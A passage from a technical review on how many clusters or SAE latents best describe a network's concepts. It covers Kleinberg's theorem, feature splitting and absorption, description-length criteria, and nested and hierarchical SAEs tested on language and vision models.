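No procedure can satisfy all three conditions. Suppose one did. By richness, it would put every photograph in its own group for some set of distances, A, and group the photographs differently for another set, B. Multiplying every distance in B by a large enough number makes them all larger than any distance in A. By scale invariance, this doesn't change the groups for B. Going from A to the enlarged B only increases distances between photographs that were in different groups, so by consistency every photograph must still be on its own. This contradicts the different grouping for B.

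Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, replied in 2008 that the consistency requirement is too strong. When the dogs in the eight photographs are close to the birds, four groups are best. Moving the dogs 12 units away changes no distance within a pair and shrinks no distance between pairs, so consistency requires the answer to remain four, even though two groups are now the more natural choice. Ackerman and Ben-David illustrate this with a drawing in which six clusters move together to form three. *Clustering Redemption* points out that shrinking the distances inside one cluster unevenly can have the opposite effect and split it in two.

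Ackerman and Ben-David therefore apply the requirements to a measure of how good a grouping is, instead of to a procedure that returns one grouping. Consistency then means only that the changes must not lower the original grouping's score. The silhouette meets this condition in the example, because moving the dogs away raises the score for four groups from 0.73 to 0.75, even though the score for two groups rises from 0.60 to 0.85 and becomes the higher one. The three requirements are compatible in this form, and Ackerman and Ben-David give several measures that meet them all.

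One of these measures, the weakest link, is the longest single step needed to travel between members of a group, divided by the shortest distance between groups. Lower values are better. With the dogs far away, it is 0.20 for two groups and 0.33 for four. With the dogs close, it is 1.00 for two groups and still 0.33 for four. It agrees with the silhouette both times, although the two measures work quite differently.

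Kleinberg's theorem is therefore poor evidence that data have no natural number of groups. Ackerman and Ben-David's reply doesn't supply a unique number either, since many measures satisfy their revised requirements and they give no rule for choosing among them. They also show that some common measures can't be used to choose the number of groups. The k-means total, for example, can nearly always be improved by dividing the groups further, so it can only compare groupings with the same number of groups.

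### Clusters as visual concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues fixed three segment sizes by hand and tried several clustering algorithms for ACE, their 2019 method for finding the concepts a classifier uses. Affinity Propagation, which determines the number of clusters automatically, typically produced 30 to 70 per class, which they then had to simplify in a second step. They report better results from k-means with 25 clusters, keeping only the 40 segments nearest each centre and discarding clusters that were too small or came from too few photographs.

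The choice of layer also affects the level of description. Earlier layers were better at matching textures and colours, and later ones were better at matching objects, so the researchers picked a late layer as a compromise.

People found the clusters coherent. When 30 participants were asked to spot the odd one out among six images, they were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. But this isn't evidence for 25 clusters over a larger number, since dividing a coherent cluster usually gives smaller coherent ones. Participants also named clusters at different levels. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head", so they disagreed about whether it showed a whole or a part.

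ACE also returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three concepts, all about equally important to the classifier. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network represents them differently or they should count as one "ocean" concept. They suggest tuning the settings for each class to capture the "inherent granularity of objects", but give no way to tell whether the tuning has succeeded. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, uses 10 clusters by default and lets the user change that number.

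### Sorting one collection in several ways

Recent methods let the user say what the groups should have in common. *Interpretable Text-Guided Image Clustering via Iterative Search* (2025) defines the task as dividing images into k clusters that fit a one-sentence request. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Centric Personalized Multiple Clustering with Multi-Modal LLMs*, argue that CLIP's activations match images to text too coarsely to capture such requests. Their AI agents search a network of related images for those that fit the user's interest.

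In *Universal Guideline-Driven Image Clustering via a Hybrid LLM Agent*, Zhong, Barton and colleagues (2026) tested how well images can be grouped by properties the user chooses. A model describes each image in terms of those properties, a second model turns the description into a list of numbers, and an ordinary clustering program groups the lists. They sorted 105 pictures of fruit by colour and then by species, and 8,029 pictures of playing cards by number and then by suit. They scored each result on a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the intended groups.

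When the program knew the number of groups, the best version scored 99.8 for fruit colour and 100 for species. For cards, the best scores were 91 for number and 89 for suit. The same pictures therefore support at least two good groupings that cut across each other. The descriptions were important for the cards because, in activations from the images alone, the layout of the symbols made cards with the same number look alike and obscured the suits.

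Specifying the property didn't always settle the level. The researchers also used HDBSCAN, a program that finds dense regions and sets the number of groups itself. On 13,000 photographs from ten classes, it produced 7,034 groups, including single photographs. These groups hardly ever mixed two classes, but they split each class into many pieces. A language model then merged groups that seemed to belong together, leaving 251. For the 13 numbers on playing cards, the count fell from 4,191 to 151. Results were much better on the small fruit collection, which scored 97.6 for colour and 100 for species after merging. For bird species and dog breeds, the researchers wrote more cautious merging instructions, so their wording helped set the level there too.

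In *Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) leave even the choice of property to the program. They describe the usual practice as trial and error, in which analysts adjust the settings until the clusters make sense to them. Their system, X-Cluster, captions every image, and a language model reads the captions and proposes properties to sort by, such as activity or location. Because no user specifies how fine the groups should be, X-Cluster sorts the images at three levels for each property. Its designers chose the number of levels, and the program determines the groups at each one. Under location, for instance, one photograph goes into "Outdoor", then "Recreation", then "Tennis Court".

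To test the system, Liu and colleagues labelled one set of everyday photographs with 64 activities, 20 moods, 19 locations and 6 times of day. They labelled a set of food photographs with 101 dishes, 15 cuisines, 5 courses and 4 diets. A single collection can therefore have several reasonable numbers of groups, depending on which property is used to sort it, even before anyone decides how finely to divide that property. Some properties have a fixed number of groups. Sorting cards by suit gives four groups whichever encoder the analyst uses, because a standard pack has four suits. Location has no fixed number, since "tennis court" and "outdoors" can be equally correct labels for the same place.

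## Why learned concepts split as the dictionary grows

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need to be told which property to sort by, but the analyst still has to choose its dictionary size. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) showed that this choice matters by training SAEs of different sizes on the same 512 neurons in a one-layer language model. The SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three. One responded mostly to letters in these strings, one to digits, and one to strings that decode into ordinary text. The SAE with 16,384 latents had many more for base64.

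At least one of these distinctions was useful to the model. Language models read text in chunks, and two digits in a row would normally share a chunk. After a chunk containing a single digit, the next character is therefore probably not a digit, and the "digit" latent did make the model less likely to predict another one. From smaller dictionaries to larger ones, some latents for mathematical and scientific writing divided and others merged, so the splits did not form a neat tree.

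Bricken and colleagues offered two readings of feature splitting. In one, the model has a definite set of true features, many of them in tight clusters, and a small dictionary summarizes each cluster coarsely. Larger dictionaries then show the same features at a finer resolution. In the other, activations form continuous families with no gaps between features, so there may be no correct number of features.

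The general "base64" latent is not privileged on either reading. If true features exist, they lie at the finest level of each cluster, and splitting should end once the dictionary has found them all. *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (2025) similarly argues that if activations were sparse mixtures of a fixed set of features, a larger SAE should find more of them until none were left.

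Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, suggested that the SAE's own loss might instead cause the splitting. The larger dictionaries contained separate latents for "the" in topology and "the" in other branches of mathematics. Till argued that the model might represent "the", "mathematics" and "topology" separately, and that the SAE might combine them because combinations lower the sparsity penalty.

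### The cost of a blue square

Suppose a vision encoder represents a blue square as the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, "blue" and "square". An SAE with a latent for each property reconstructs this activation by giving each latent a weight of 1, for a total of 2. The activation has length √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41, so a single "blue square" latent pointing in the same direction can reconstruct it equally well with a weight of 1.41.

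The combined latent lowers the penalty by 0.59λ on every blue square, where λ is the sparsity coefficient. Designs that keep only the k largest weights create a similar incentive, because the combined latent uses one of the k places instead of two.

Leask and colleagues use an example with three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and shape, can rebuild all nine combinations. Six combined latents would cover only six of the nine, so a dictionary of six does better with the simple properties. A dictionary of nine can hold a latent for every combination, and these can replace the simpler latents because each object then needs one active latent instead of two. This saving grows with the number of properties, but so does the number of latents required.

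| Properties in each patch | Separate latents | Summed weights | Combined latents | Summed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 colours, 3 shapes | 6 | 2 | 9 | 1.41 |
| 10 colours, 10 shapes, 10 textures | 30 | 3 | 1,000 | 1.73 |

Most dictionaries fall somewhere between these two schemes, and how often a combination occurs then affects whether it gets a latent. Suppose λ is 0.1, blue squares make up 10% of patches, and an unrelated texture with its own direction appears in 0.1%. Adding a "blue square" latent lowers the average loss by about 0.006, even though the dictionary could already describe blue squares. Adding a latent for the texture, which the dictionary can't describe at all, lowers it by only about 0.0009. As Till warned, an SAE can keep refining its description of common things while it misses rare ones.

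Lowering λ weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it, because using one latent still incurs a smaller penalty than using two. Till doubted that any value would work well, because a penalty weak enough to discourage combinations might also let single latents mix unrelated concepts.

The example assumes that the encoder uses separate directions for "blue" and "square", which can be hard to establish even with artificial data. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* describes an experiment, inspired by pairs of colours and shapes, in which SAEs appeared to learn combinations instead of the true features. After a reader analysed the mathematics of the first dataset in the post's comments, one of the experimenters agreed that its true features were not the ones they had intended, so the SAE wasn't really learning combinations there. Similarly, an encoder might have its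 own direction for blue squares, in which case a "blue square" latent would describe the encoder correctly.

### Why "dog" and "labrador" can't both survive

"Blue" and "square" can each occur without the other, but a labrador is always a dog. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that this difference matters even when the dictionary's size is fixed. It derives a condition that the latents must satisfy if no small change to the dictionary can lower the loss.

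For each latent, take its weight on a patch, subtract its average weight over all patches, and divide by that average. The result, r, is −1 when the latent is off, 0 when its weight is average and 1 when its weight is twice the average. Now take two latents, A and B, whose directions are at an angle θ. Among the patches where A is off, the condition requires

lowest r of B ≤ −cos θ ≤ highest r of B

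Dorrell's full condition applies to all the latents at once, but this pairwise version is enough to rule out many hierarchies. Let A be "dog" and B be "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so its r is always −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the two latents must have the same direction. If their directions differ, some small change will lower the loss.

One such change is to tilt the "labrador" direction slightly towards "dog". The "labrador" latent then supplies some of the dog-like part of each labrador patch, and the "dog" latent can supply less. Chanin and colleagues worked out the saving for a simplified loss, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, explain. If the two directions start out perpendicular, every direction is kept at length one, and "labrador" takes over a share δ of the work of "dog", the summed weights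 on a labrador patch are

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

The sum is 2 when δ is 0, 1.62 when it is 0.5 and 1.41 when it is 1. It keeps falling as δ increases, while the SAE still reconstructs the patch exactly. When δ is 1, the "dog" latent no longer responds to labradors. This can happen if the labrador direction has a negative influence on that latent.

The same change doesn't work for "blue" and "square". Tilting "square" towards "blue" would add unwanted blue to every red square, and the SAE couldn't subtract it because weights can't be negative. Dorrell's condition therefore allows both latents to remain, at least until the dictionary is large enough to include "blue square".

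The "dog" latent has undergone feature absorption, in which a general latent stops activating on cases that a more specific one covers. This produces a stable dictionary because the latents no longer activate on the same patches. Suppose dogs appear in 20% of patches and labradors in 5%, each with the same weight whenever they appear. After absorption, the old "dog" latent responds only to the other 15%. When the old "dog" latent is off, the r of "labrador" ranges from −1 to 19, and when "labrador" is off, the r of the old "dog" latent ranges from −1 to 5.7. Since −cos θ is always between −1 and 1, the condition now holds at any angle.

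Splitting achieves the same result by replacing "dog" with a separate latent for each breed. Dorrell describes absorption as a special case of splitting, in which one of the narrower categories is "none of the others". A large dictionary that contains "labrador" and "husky" but no "dog" is therefore poor evidence that the encoder doesn't represent dogs in general. Even if the encoder represented both levels, the loss would still push the SAE to remove the overlap.

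Small dictionaries also distort concepts, so their coarse concepts are not a neutral baseline for larger ones. If a dictionary has a "dog" latent but none for labradors, under Dorrell's conditions the "dog" latent must include part of the labrador direction, so it partly reflects the breeds in the training images. Shi and colleagues also describe hedging, in which an SAE with too few latents merges concepts that tend to occur together.

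The clearest example of absorption in a trained network comes from Gemma 2, a language model. One SAE had a latent that identified words beginning with S fairly well but did not activate on "short", which activated a separate latent. Removing the "short" latent's contribution greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter, so this latent had absorbed the spelling information. Absorption affected up to about 35% of cases in some dictionaries and became more common as dictionaries grew. The 35% figure covers only first letters and depends on cut-offs set by hand.

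### Where splitting would stop

With unlimited latents, the incentive to combine latents continues far beyond breeds of dog. A single latent can reconstruct all the activations on one ray (a straight line running outwards from the SAE's constant offset b), because they differ only in strength. If a patch uses two latents that point in different directions, a new latent pointing at the patch's activation can always reconstruct it with less total weight. Dorrell concludes that the best very large dictionary gives each ray of data its own latent.

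If the data lie on only a few rays, splitting stops early. When Dorrell trained an SAE with 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, it used four, one for each arm. If a vision encoder placed every bird patch on one ray, with only the strength varying, there would likewise be no reason for "bird" to split. Whether "bird" split would depend on how the encoder arranges its activations, even though the SAE sets the rule for stopping.

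The sparsity weight, λ, also sets a point at which splitting stops. With the loss given earlier, adding a latent can help only if some patch has a reconstruction error greater than λ/2, measured as the distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. (Dorrell writes the penalty as 2λ, so the threshold in the paper is λ.) An SAE never rebuilds the activation exactly, because making each weight slightly too small lowers the penalty by more than it raises the reconstruction term of the loss. For the blue square, the "blue" and "square" weights are each too small by λ/2, which gives a total error of 0.71λ, so another latent helps. A dedicated "blue square" latent leaves an error of exactly λ/2, and no further latent would help with that patch.

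Activations within λ/2 of b need no latent, so raising λ reduces the number required. But it doesn't make all labradors share one latent. Two labrador patches that point in slightly different directions can't both meet the limit with the same latent, because its direction can't match both exactly. Unless patches line up exactly, the dictionary ends up with close to one latent per patch, which is much finer than anything people would call a concept.

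In practice, the dictionary runs out of latents long before that. Finer splits also reduce the loss by less. With λ at 0.1, separate latents for two activations of length one that are 10 degrees apart reduce it by about 0.007 per patch, compared with 0.056 for a dedicated "blue square" latent. A dictionary of limited size therefore tends to make the splits that reduce the loss most. Which splits those are depends on how often things appear in the training images as well as how much they differ, so another collection of photographs could lead to different splits.

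The theory describes an idealised form of dictionary learning that finds the best possible weights for every activation. A real SAE has to compute its weights with one multiplication and a cut-off, which can prevent it from reaching the ideal solution. Dorrell's conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary that meets them may not be the best one.

Dorrell tested the conditions on an SAE for GPT-2, a language model. On the kind of English text used in training, none of the roughly 14 million pairings of 3,700 latents violated them. Violations appeared when the SAE processed French, German or computer code, and they tended to involve one latent that was active only when another was. For example, in French text, a certain grammatical latent was active only when a latent for French loan words was, and the loan-word latent was active across much of the text. The SAE had removed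 overlaps between concepts as they occurred in its training data, and some overlaps returned when the data changed.

### Splitting and fragmentation in images

Much of the systematic evidence on dictionary size comes from text. Shi and colleagues describe a benchmark of more than 200 SAEs for language models, in which increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents made absorption worse in six of the seven designs. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which studies activations that summarise pieces of text, compares each latent with its nearest match in a smaller SAE. Larger dictionaries had less close matches. Some latents recurred, but others had little in common with any in the smaller dictionary, so growth adds new concepts as well as splitting old ones.

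*DB-KSVD* (2025) points out that vision has no standard benchmark of this kind. Its experiments on DINOv2 vary how many directions can be active at once but always use a dictionary of 4,096 directions, so they can't show whether a "dog" latent would split in a larger one.

Image SAEs do contain some fairly general latents. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) trained an SAE on each layer of a 40-layer DINOv2 and compared the image classes that activated each latent. At layer 24, most latents responded either to a single class or to many dissimilar ones. At layer 36, one latent responded to both orcas and grey whales. This fits Dorrell's theory, which allows a "whale" latent unless there is also an "orca" latent that is active only when "whale" is. As with clusters, the choice of layer affects how general the concepts are.

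A concept can also split within a single image. Mencattini and colleagues found that SAEs for DINOv2 often use different latents for neighbouring patches of the same grass or ceiling. A map of the "grass" latent's activity then has holes in the middle of a lawn. Unlike the breeds that "dog" splits into, these pieces needn't correspond to any narrower kind of thing.

The researchers attribute part of this fragmentation to the SAE's loss, which effectively treats the concepts in one patch as independent of those in the next. The total loss is the sum of the losses on individual patches, so shuffling the patches of every image would leave it unchanged. In DINOv2, however, a patch's neighbours predict its activation better than the same number of patches from elsewhere in the image, and nearby patches are more alike than distant ones at every depth of the network.

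Spatial-SAE addresses this by describing each patch in two parts. The shared part represents what the patch has in common with its surroundings, and the SAE estimates it only from the neighbouring patches. The local part represents whatever is left, such as an edge or a small object. An extra loss term encourages neighbouring patches to have similar shared parts and different local parts.

Mencattini and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with known concepts, using four kinds of SAE. Across the four kinds, Spatial-SAE recovered the concepts better in 288 of 300 settings (96%). It did better in every comparison for two of them and in about 86% for the standard design, which sets negative weights to zero. Varying only the strength of the extra term showed that the term itself improved a measure of whether the right concepts were active by up to 6.9 percentage points. However, the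 artificial data contained concepts that spread over neighbouring patches, as Spatial-SAE assumes, although the researchers avoided generating them from exactly the same model.

They then used DINOv2 activations from photographs with labelled regions. For each label, they compared the best single latent with a classifier trained on the labels. In the design that keeps the k largest weights, the best latents reached 57.5% of the classifier's score with an ordinary SAE and 65.4% with Spatial-SAE. Spatial-SAE's latents also matched whole regions better, and a language model rated them as more coherent in a blind comparison.

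These gains usually came with less accurate reconstruction. On the artificial data, Spatial-SAE rebuilt activations less accurately in every comparison for three of the four kinds of SAE, and more accurately in every comparison for the fourth. On DINOv2, the ordinary SAE explained a larger share of the variation, by 0.11 for patterns that change slowly across the image and by 0.37 for patterns that change sharply from one patch to the next. The researchers consider this loss modest because they believe that concepts mostly lie in the slower patterns.

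The extra term favours concepts that cover connected regions, which is reasonable for lawns and ceilings but less obviously so for a bird's eye or the edge of a feather. The scoring also favours these concepts because it uses labelled regions. Spatial-SAE therefore gives good evidence that the loss causes some fragmentation, but not that whole regions are the encoder's natural units.

### What comes from the SAE and what might come from the network

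An SAE's loss can favour splitting even when the data contain no finer concepts. Shi and colleagues describe a test in which Makelov and colleagues considered artificial activations that formed two round clusters in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two for sparsity weights up to about 7. Counting the latents that replace a concept is therefore not a reliable way to count its real subdivisions.

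SAEs can also divide up differences that hardly affect what the network does. Shi and colleagues report that a language model's activations varied greatly along one direction, although changing them along it had almost no effect on the output after the first chunk of text. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents for this direction, while an SAE that Braun and colleagues trained to preserve both the model's output and its later activations used two.

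Till proposed penalising latents with similar directions to test how much of the splitting is avoidable. A reader tried a version of this on a one-layer language model with 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, with about the same number of latents active. The experiment was quick and didn't establish that the new latents represented simpler concepts, but it suggests that good reconstruction doesn't require tight clusters of similar latents.

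The network still constrains where splits can occur. An SAE can reliably separate labradors from huskies only if the encoder gives the two breeds different activations. Training the network also gives its activations structure that an SAE can find. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their language model and trained another SAE on the resulting activations. Many of its latents responded to single words, and the researchers could make little sense of the others.

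They also suggested why a network might need specific features. A model with separate features for "the" and "physics" can raise the probability of words that follow "the" and of words common in physics, but it can only add these effects. A dedicated feature for "the" in physics could make a sharper prediction. The larger dictionaries did contain latents with more specific effects. In mathematical writing, the general latent for "the" favoured words like "denominator" and "theorem", while a narrower one for machine learning favoured "dataset" and "classifier".

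This difference alone doesn't show that the model uses the narrower feature, because a latent that only combined "the" with "machine learning" would also make those words more likely. Similarly, a "labrador" latent may affect an image classifier differently from a "dog" latent only because it combines "dog" with short yellow fur. An effect that differed from the sum of the separate contributions of "dog", "short fur" and "yellow" would be better evidence that the split reflects the network.

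## Choosing one dictionary size or keeping several levels

Because splitting can continue far beyond any level people find useful, some researchers have looked for a criterion for choosing one dictionary size. Others train dictionaries that hold general and specific concepts together, because they see the whole hierarchy, rather than any single level, as the natural object.

### What a larger dictionary adds

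Leask and colleagues compared SAEs for two language models. Eight were for one layer of GPT-2 Small and had 768 to 98,304 latents, and two were for Gemma 2 and had 16,384 and 32,768. Their first method, SAE stitching, inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If inserting a latent reduces the reconstruction error, it supplied information the smaller SAE lacked. If the error grows, the smaller SAE already had that information and now counts it twice.

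Trying every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted the larger SAE's latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A latent counted as new if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 for GPT-2 or 0.4 for Gemma 2. The rest counted as versions of latents the smaller SAE already had. The researchers chose both thresholds after exploring the data, so the share of new latents partly reflects their choice.

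A small dictionary is incomplete as well as coarse. The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 that were new relative to the SAE with 768. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On text that activated this latent, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other text, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. The researchers could turn each SAE into the next larger one, through four doublings, by adding the new latents and then replacing the smaller SAE's latents with their counterparts from the larger one. Both steps reduced the error on average.

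Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". To break such latents down, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first. It had 2,304 latents and represented each of 49,152 directions with about four of them. The direction for "Einstein" broke down into scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The direction for the Android operating system included mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

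A language model given the descriptions of these ingredients picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so "Einstein" may contain something missing from its listed ingredients. The meta-SAE's latents closely resembled those of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, and another meta-SAE might divide them further, so "scientist" may be divisible too.

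Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible concepts. They advise researchers to train dictionaries of several sizes and choose the one that suits the task. They leave open whether such a list exists, and they don't say which size suits which task.

### Choosing a size for images

*Med-SegLens* (2026), which studies networks that outline structures in medical images, tests dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as large as the activation. The smallest gave broad concepts that were hard to interpret. The largest split concepts into fragments and left many latents that never became active. The middle size gave the best balance, but with only three sizes tested, the best multiple could be anywhere between 8 and 32.

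Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, judged SAEs against labels written by people. They trained four SAE designs on CLIP and DINOv2 activations, with 128 to 4,096 latents. One image collection showed birds, labelled for 312 attributes such as breast pattern, and the other showed everyday scenes, labelled with the objects in them. For each label, a program selected up to three latents and predicted that the label applied whenever at least one of them was active. Larger dictionaries offer more chances of a lucky match, so the researchers subtracted an untrained SAE's score.

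A latent can match a label without representing the concept. For example, a latent that responds to brown birds could match "spotted breast" if spotted breasts usually occur on brown birds. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in one respect. In one pair, a bird's plain breast became spotted, and in another, a car disappeared from a street. The latents matched to "spotted breast" should become active when the spots appear.

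For SAEs trained on CLIP, the size that best matched the bird labels ranged from 256 latents in one design to 4,096, the largest size tested, in another. In the design that keeps the k largest weights, matching was best at 2,048 latents, but the response to the edited birds peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply, so many of the extra matches were probably coincidental. For the everyday scenes, matching levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 latents. Beyond that, the response to edits worsened in three of the four designs, though in one of them only at 4,096. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes.

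These results from images are some evidence of a peak, but its position depends on the design of the SAE, the photographs and the measure of success. Klotz and colleagues also point out that the labels limit what the test can find, because it gives no credit to a latent for a distinction that nobody labelled. "Moderate" is also relative. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the same version of CLIP with dictionaries of 6,144 to 24,576 latents, all larger than any Klotz and colleagues tried. Their own SAE design became both sparser and more accurate as the dictionary grew.

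### Counting bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed a criterion that needs no human labels. It resembles Dennett's test for real patterns: the best SAE is the one that gives the shortest description of the activations, for a fixed amount of error. Imagine sending activations to a friend who already has the dictionary. For each activation, you have to specify which latents are active and how strongly, which takes at most about

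k(B + log₂ n) bits

where k is the number of active latents, B is the number of bits used for each weight and n is the dictionary size. You also have to send the dictionary once, but that cost becomes negligible when there are enough activations.

An SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active and 7 bits per weight, needs 1,405 bits to describe an activation. Sending the 768 original numbers at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible text of 128 chunks, with only one active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues report that this would take 13,993 bits. Their formula gives about 2,006, which is still more than the SAE needs. The comparison somewhat favours the SAE, because it reproduces only 93% of the variation in the activations.

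Doubling the dictionary adds one bit to the description for each active latent. Going from 25,000 latents to 50,000 would therefore shorten the description only if at least three of the 65 active latents became unnecessary. An ordinary sparsity penalty does not penalize dictionary size.

The criterion also limits the combining of concepts. Suppose that 10% of patches are blue and 10% are square. If a latent is active with probability p, recording whether it is active takes on average

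H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

If "blue" and "square" each apply to 10% of patches, encoding them with separate latents takes 2 × H(0.1), or 0.938 bits per patch. A dictionary could instead have three latents, for blue squares, other blue things and other squares. If colour and shape are independent, blue squares make up 1% of patches and the three latents take 0.954 bits, which is more than the separate latents. If blue squares make up 5% of patches, the three latents take only 0.859 bits. The two options take the same number of bits when blue squares make up about 2.5% of patches. A penalty on the number of active latents, by contrast, favours the three-latent option however rare blue squares are.

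Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits to find which dictionary size gives the shortest description, comparing only SAEs with the same reconstruction error. In small dictionaries with many active latents, the latents stood for dots and small fragments, while in large dictionaries with few active latents, they looked like whole digits from the training set. The shortest description came from a dictionary of intermediate size, whose latents stood for strokes that could appear in several digits. The size that minimised description length therefore also gave concepts that make sense to people, although strokes are parts of digits rather than kinds of digit.

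The criterion has some support from artificial data, where the correct number of features is known. Ayonrinde and colleagues cite experiments in which a related measure changed direction at dictionary sizes that matched this number. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025) applies the same reasoning to small colour photographs. Its method concentrates activity on fewer dictionary entries, which shortens the description, but the paper doesn't examine whether those entries are general or specific.

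Description length passes the first of the five tests, since its optimum is at an intermediate dictionary size. It is weaker on the second, because the analyst has to choose how much error to allow and how finely to round the weights. Error can mean inaccurate reconstruction or a change in the network's output, and the best dictionary for one may not be the best for the other.

The same criterion gives a reason not to choose a single level. Suppose that 20% of images show animals and 5% show birds. After absorption, an ordinary SAE has one latent for birds and another for all other animals, which together take 0.896 bits per image to encode. A hierarchical code records whether there is an animal and, only if there is, whether it is a bird, which takes 0.884 bits. The saving here is small, but Ayonrinde and colleagues show that the hierarchical code is always shorter.

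### Training on several levels at once

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, keep several levels by nesting small dictionaries inside larger ones, like Russian dolls. Their main example, for Gemma 2, has 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 have to rebuild every activation on their own, and so do the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, as well as the full set. Apart from a minor term, the loss is the sum of the errors at all five sizes:

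L = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the version rebuilt from only the first m latents.

This protects a general latent from absorption. Suppose a labrador patch is the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, "dog" and "labrador", and that only "dog" is in the first group. If the "dog" latent didn't activate on labradors, the first group's squared error on these patches would be 2. If it does activate, the error is 1. A "labrador" latent in a later group can't reduce the first group's error, because it isn't used in the first reconstruction. But two latents in the same group are always used in the same reconstructions, so nesting does nothing to stop one from absorbing part of the other.

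With an average of 40 active latents, absorption in the first-letter spelling test fell from 0.49 for an ordinary SAE to 0.05. The latents were also less like combinations, since meta-SAEs explained 42% of the variation in their directions instead of 55%. Accuracy fell slightly, from 72% of the variation in activations to 70%. Bussmann and colleagues have good evidence that much splitting and absorption comes from the usual training loss, at least in language models.

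The vision version by Zaigrajew and colleagues nests the number of active latents instead of the dictionary size. It rebuilds each CLIP activation from the one or two strongest latents, then from 4, 8, 16 and so on, and takes a weighted sum of the errors. The researchers describe the result as a "natural hierarchy of features", in which the strongest latents represent the coarse concepts. But a latent's place in this hierarchy depends on the image. "Snow" might be the strongest latent for a photograph of a glacier and the fiftieth for one of a robin on a snowy branch.

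Other designs build the hierarchy into the SAE. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) starts from the finding that, in language models, the direction for "corgi" is the direction for "dog" plus whatever distinguishes corgis from other dogs. In its H-SAE, each general latent has a small SAE of its own, with 16 or 64 specific latents. Only one of these can be active at a time, and only when the general latent is active. Training also penalises the error left by the general latents alone, at a tenth of the weight of the full error, so that they are meaningful without the specific ones.

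H-SAE therefore assumes exactly two levels, with the same number of children for every parent and one parent for every child. A latent for "red breast" could belong under "red" or under "breast", but not both. If a photograph shows a corgi and a poodle, a single activation for the whole image can't include both breeds under "dog".

On Gemma 2, H-SAE rebuilt activations more accurately than an ordinary SAE with the same number of general latents, and had less absorption. Muchane and colleagues show examples such as a "marriage" latent with "divorce" and "engagement" beneath it, which are related to marriage but are not kinds of marriage. They selected examples in which the specific latents were strongly active, and report that some latents remained hard to interpret. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, argue that a child should be tied to its parent in reconstruction, as well as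 being active only when its parent is. With this added condition, they report better pairs of general and specific latents in language models.

The matching-pursuit SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) has no fixed levels. It computes the weights one at a time by finding the latent that best fits the activation, subtracting its contribution and repeating the search on what is left. For the labrador patch, it could pick "dog" first and "labrador" second. The remainder after each step is perpendicular to the direction just removed, so the next latent tends to describe something different.

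This procedure suits data in which concepts at different levels have perpendicular directions, while concepts at the same level, such as two breeds, may have similar ones. Costa and colleagues generated artificial data with this structure and found that their SAE recovered it better than existing designs, including one with nested dictionaries. But the procedure doesn't guarantee that the SAE will keep "dog". If the dictionary also contains a latent that points in the same direction as the whole labrador activation, the SAE will select that latent first because it fits the activation better than "dog" does.

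### Testing the hierarchies on images

Grandien and colleagues tested all these kinds of SAE except *Tree SAE*'s, along with an ordinary SAE and one that gives separate groups of latents different sparsity penalties. They first set out what a good hierarchy requires. For a general latent "bird" and a more specific latent "robin", the requirements are:

- **Interpretability:** each latent should stand for something people can recognise. The researchers approximate this by how similar the images that activate it are to one another.
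- **Abstractness:** "robin" should be more specific than "bird". The score is the share of parent–child pairs in which the child's images are more alike than the parent's.
- **Sibling similarity:** "robin" should resemble the other latents under "bird".
- **Implication:** when "robin" is active, "bird" should be active too.
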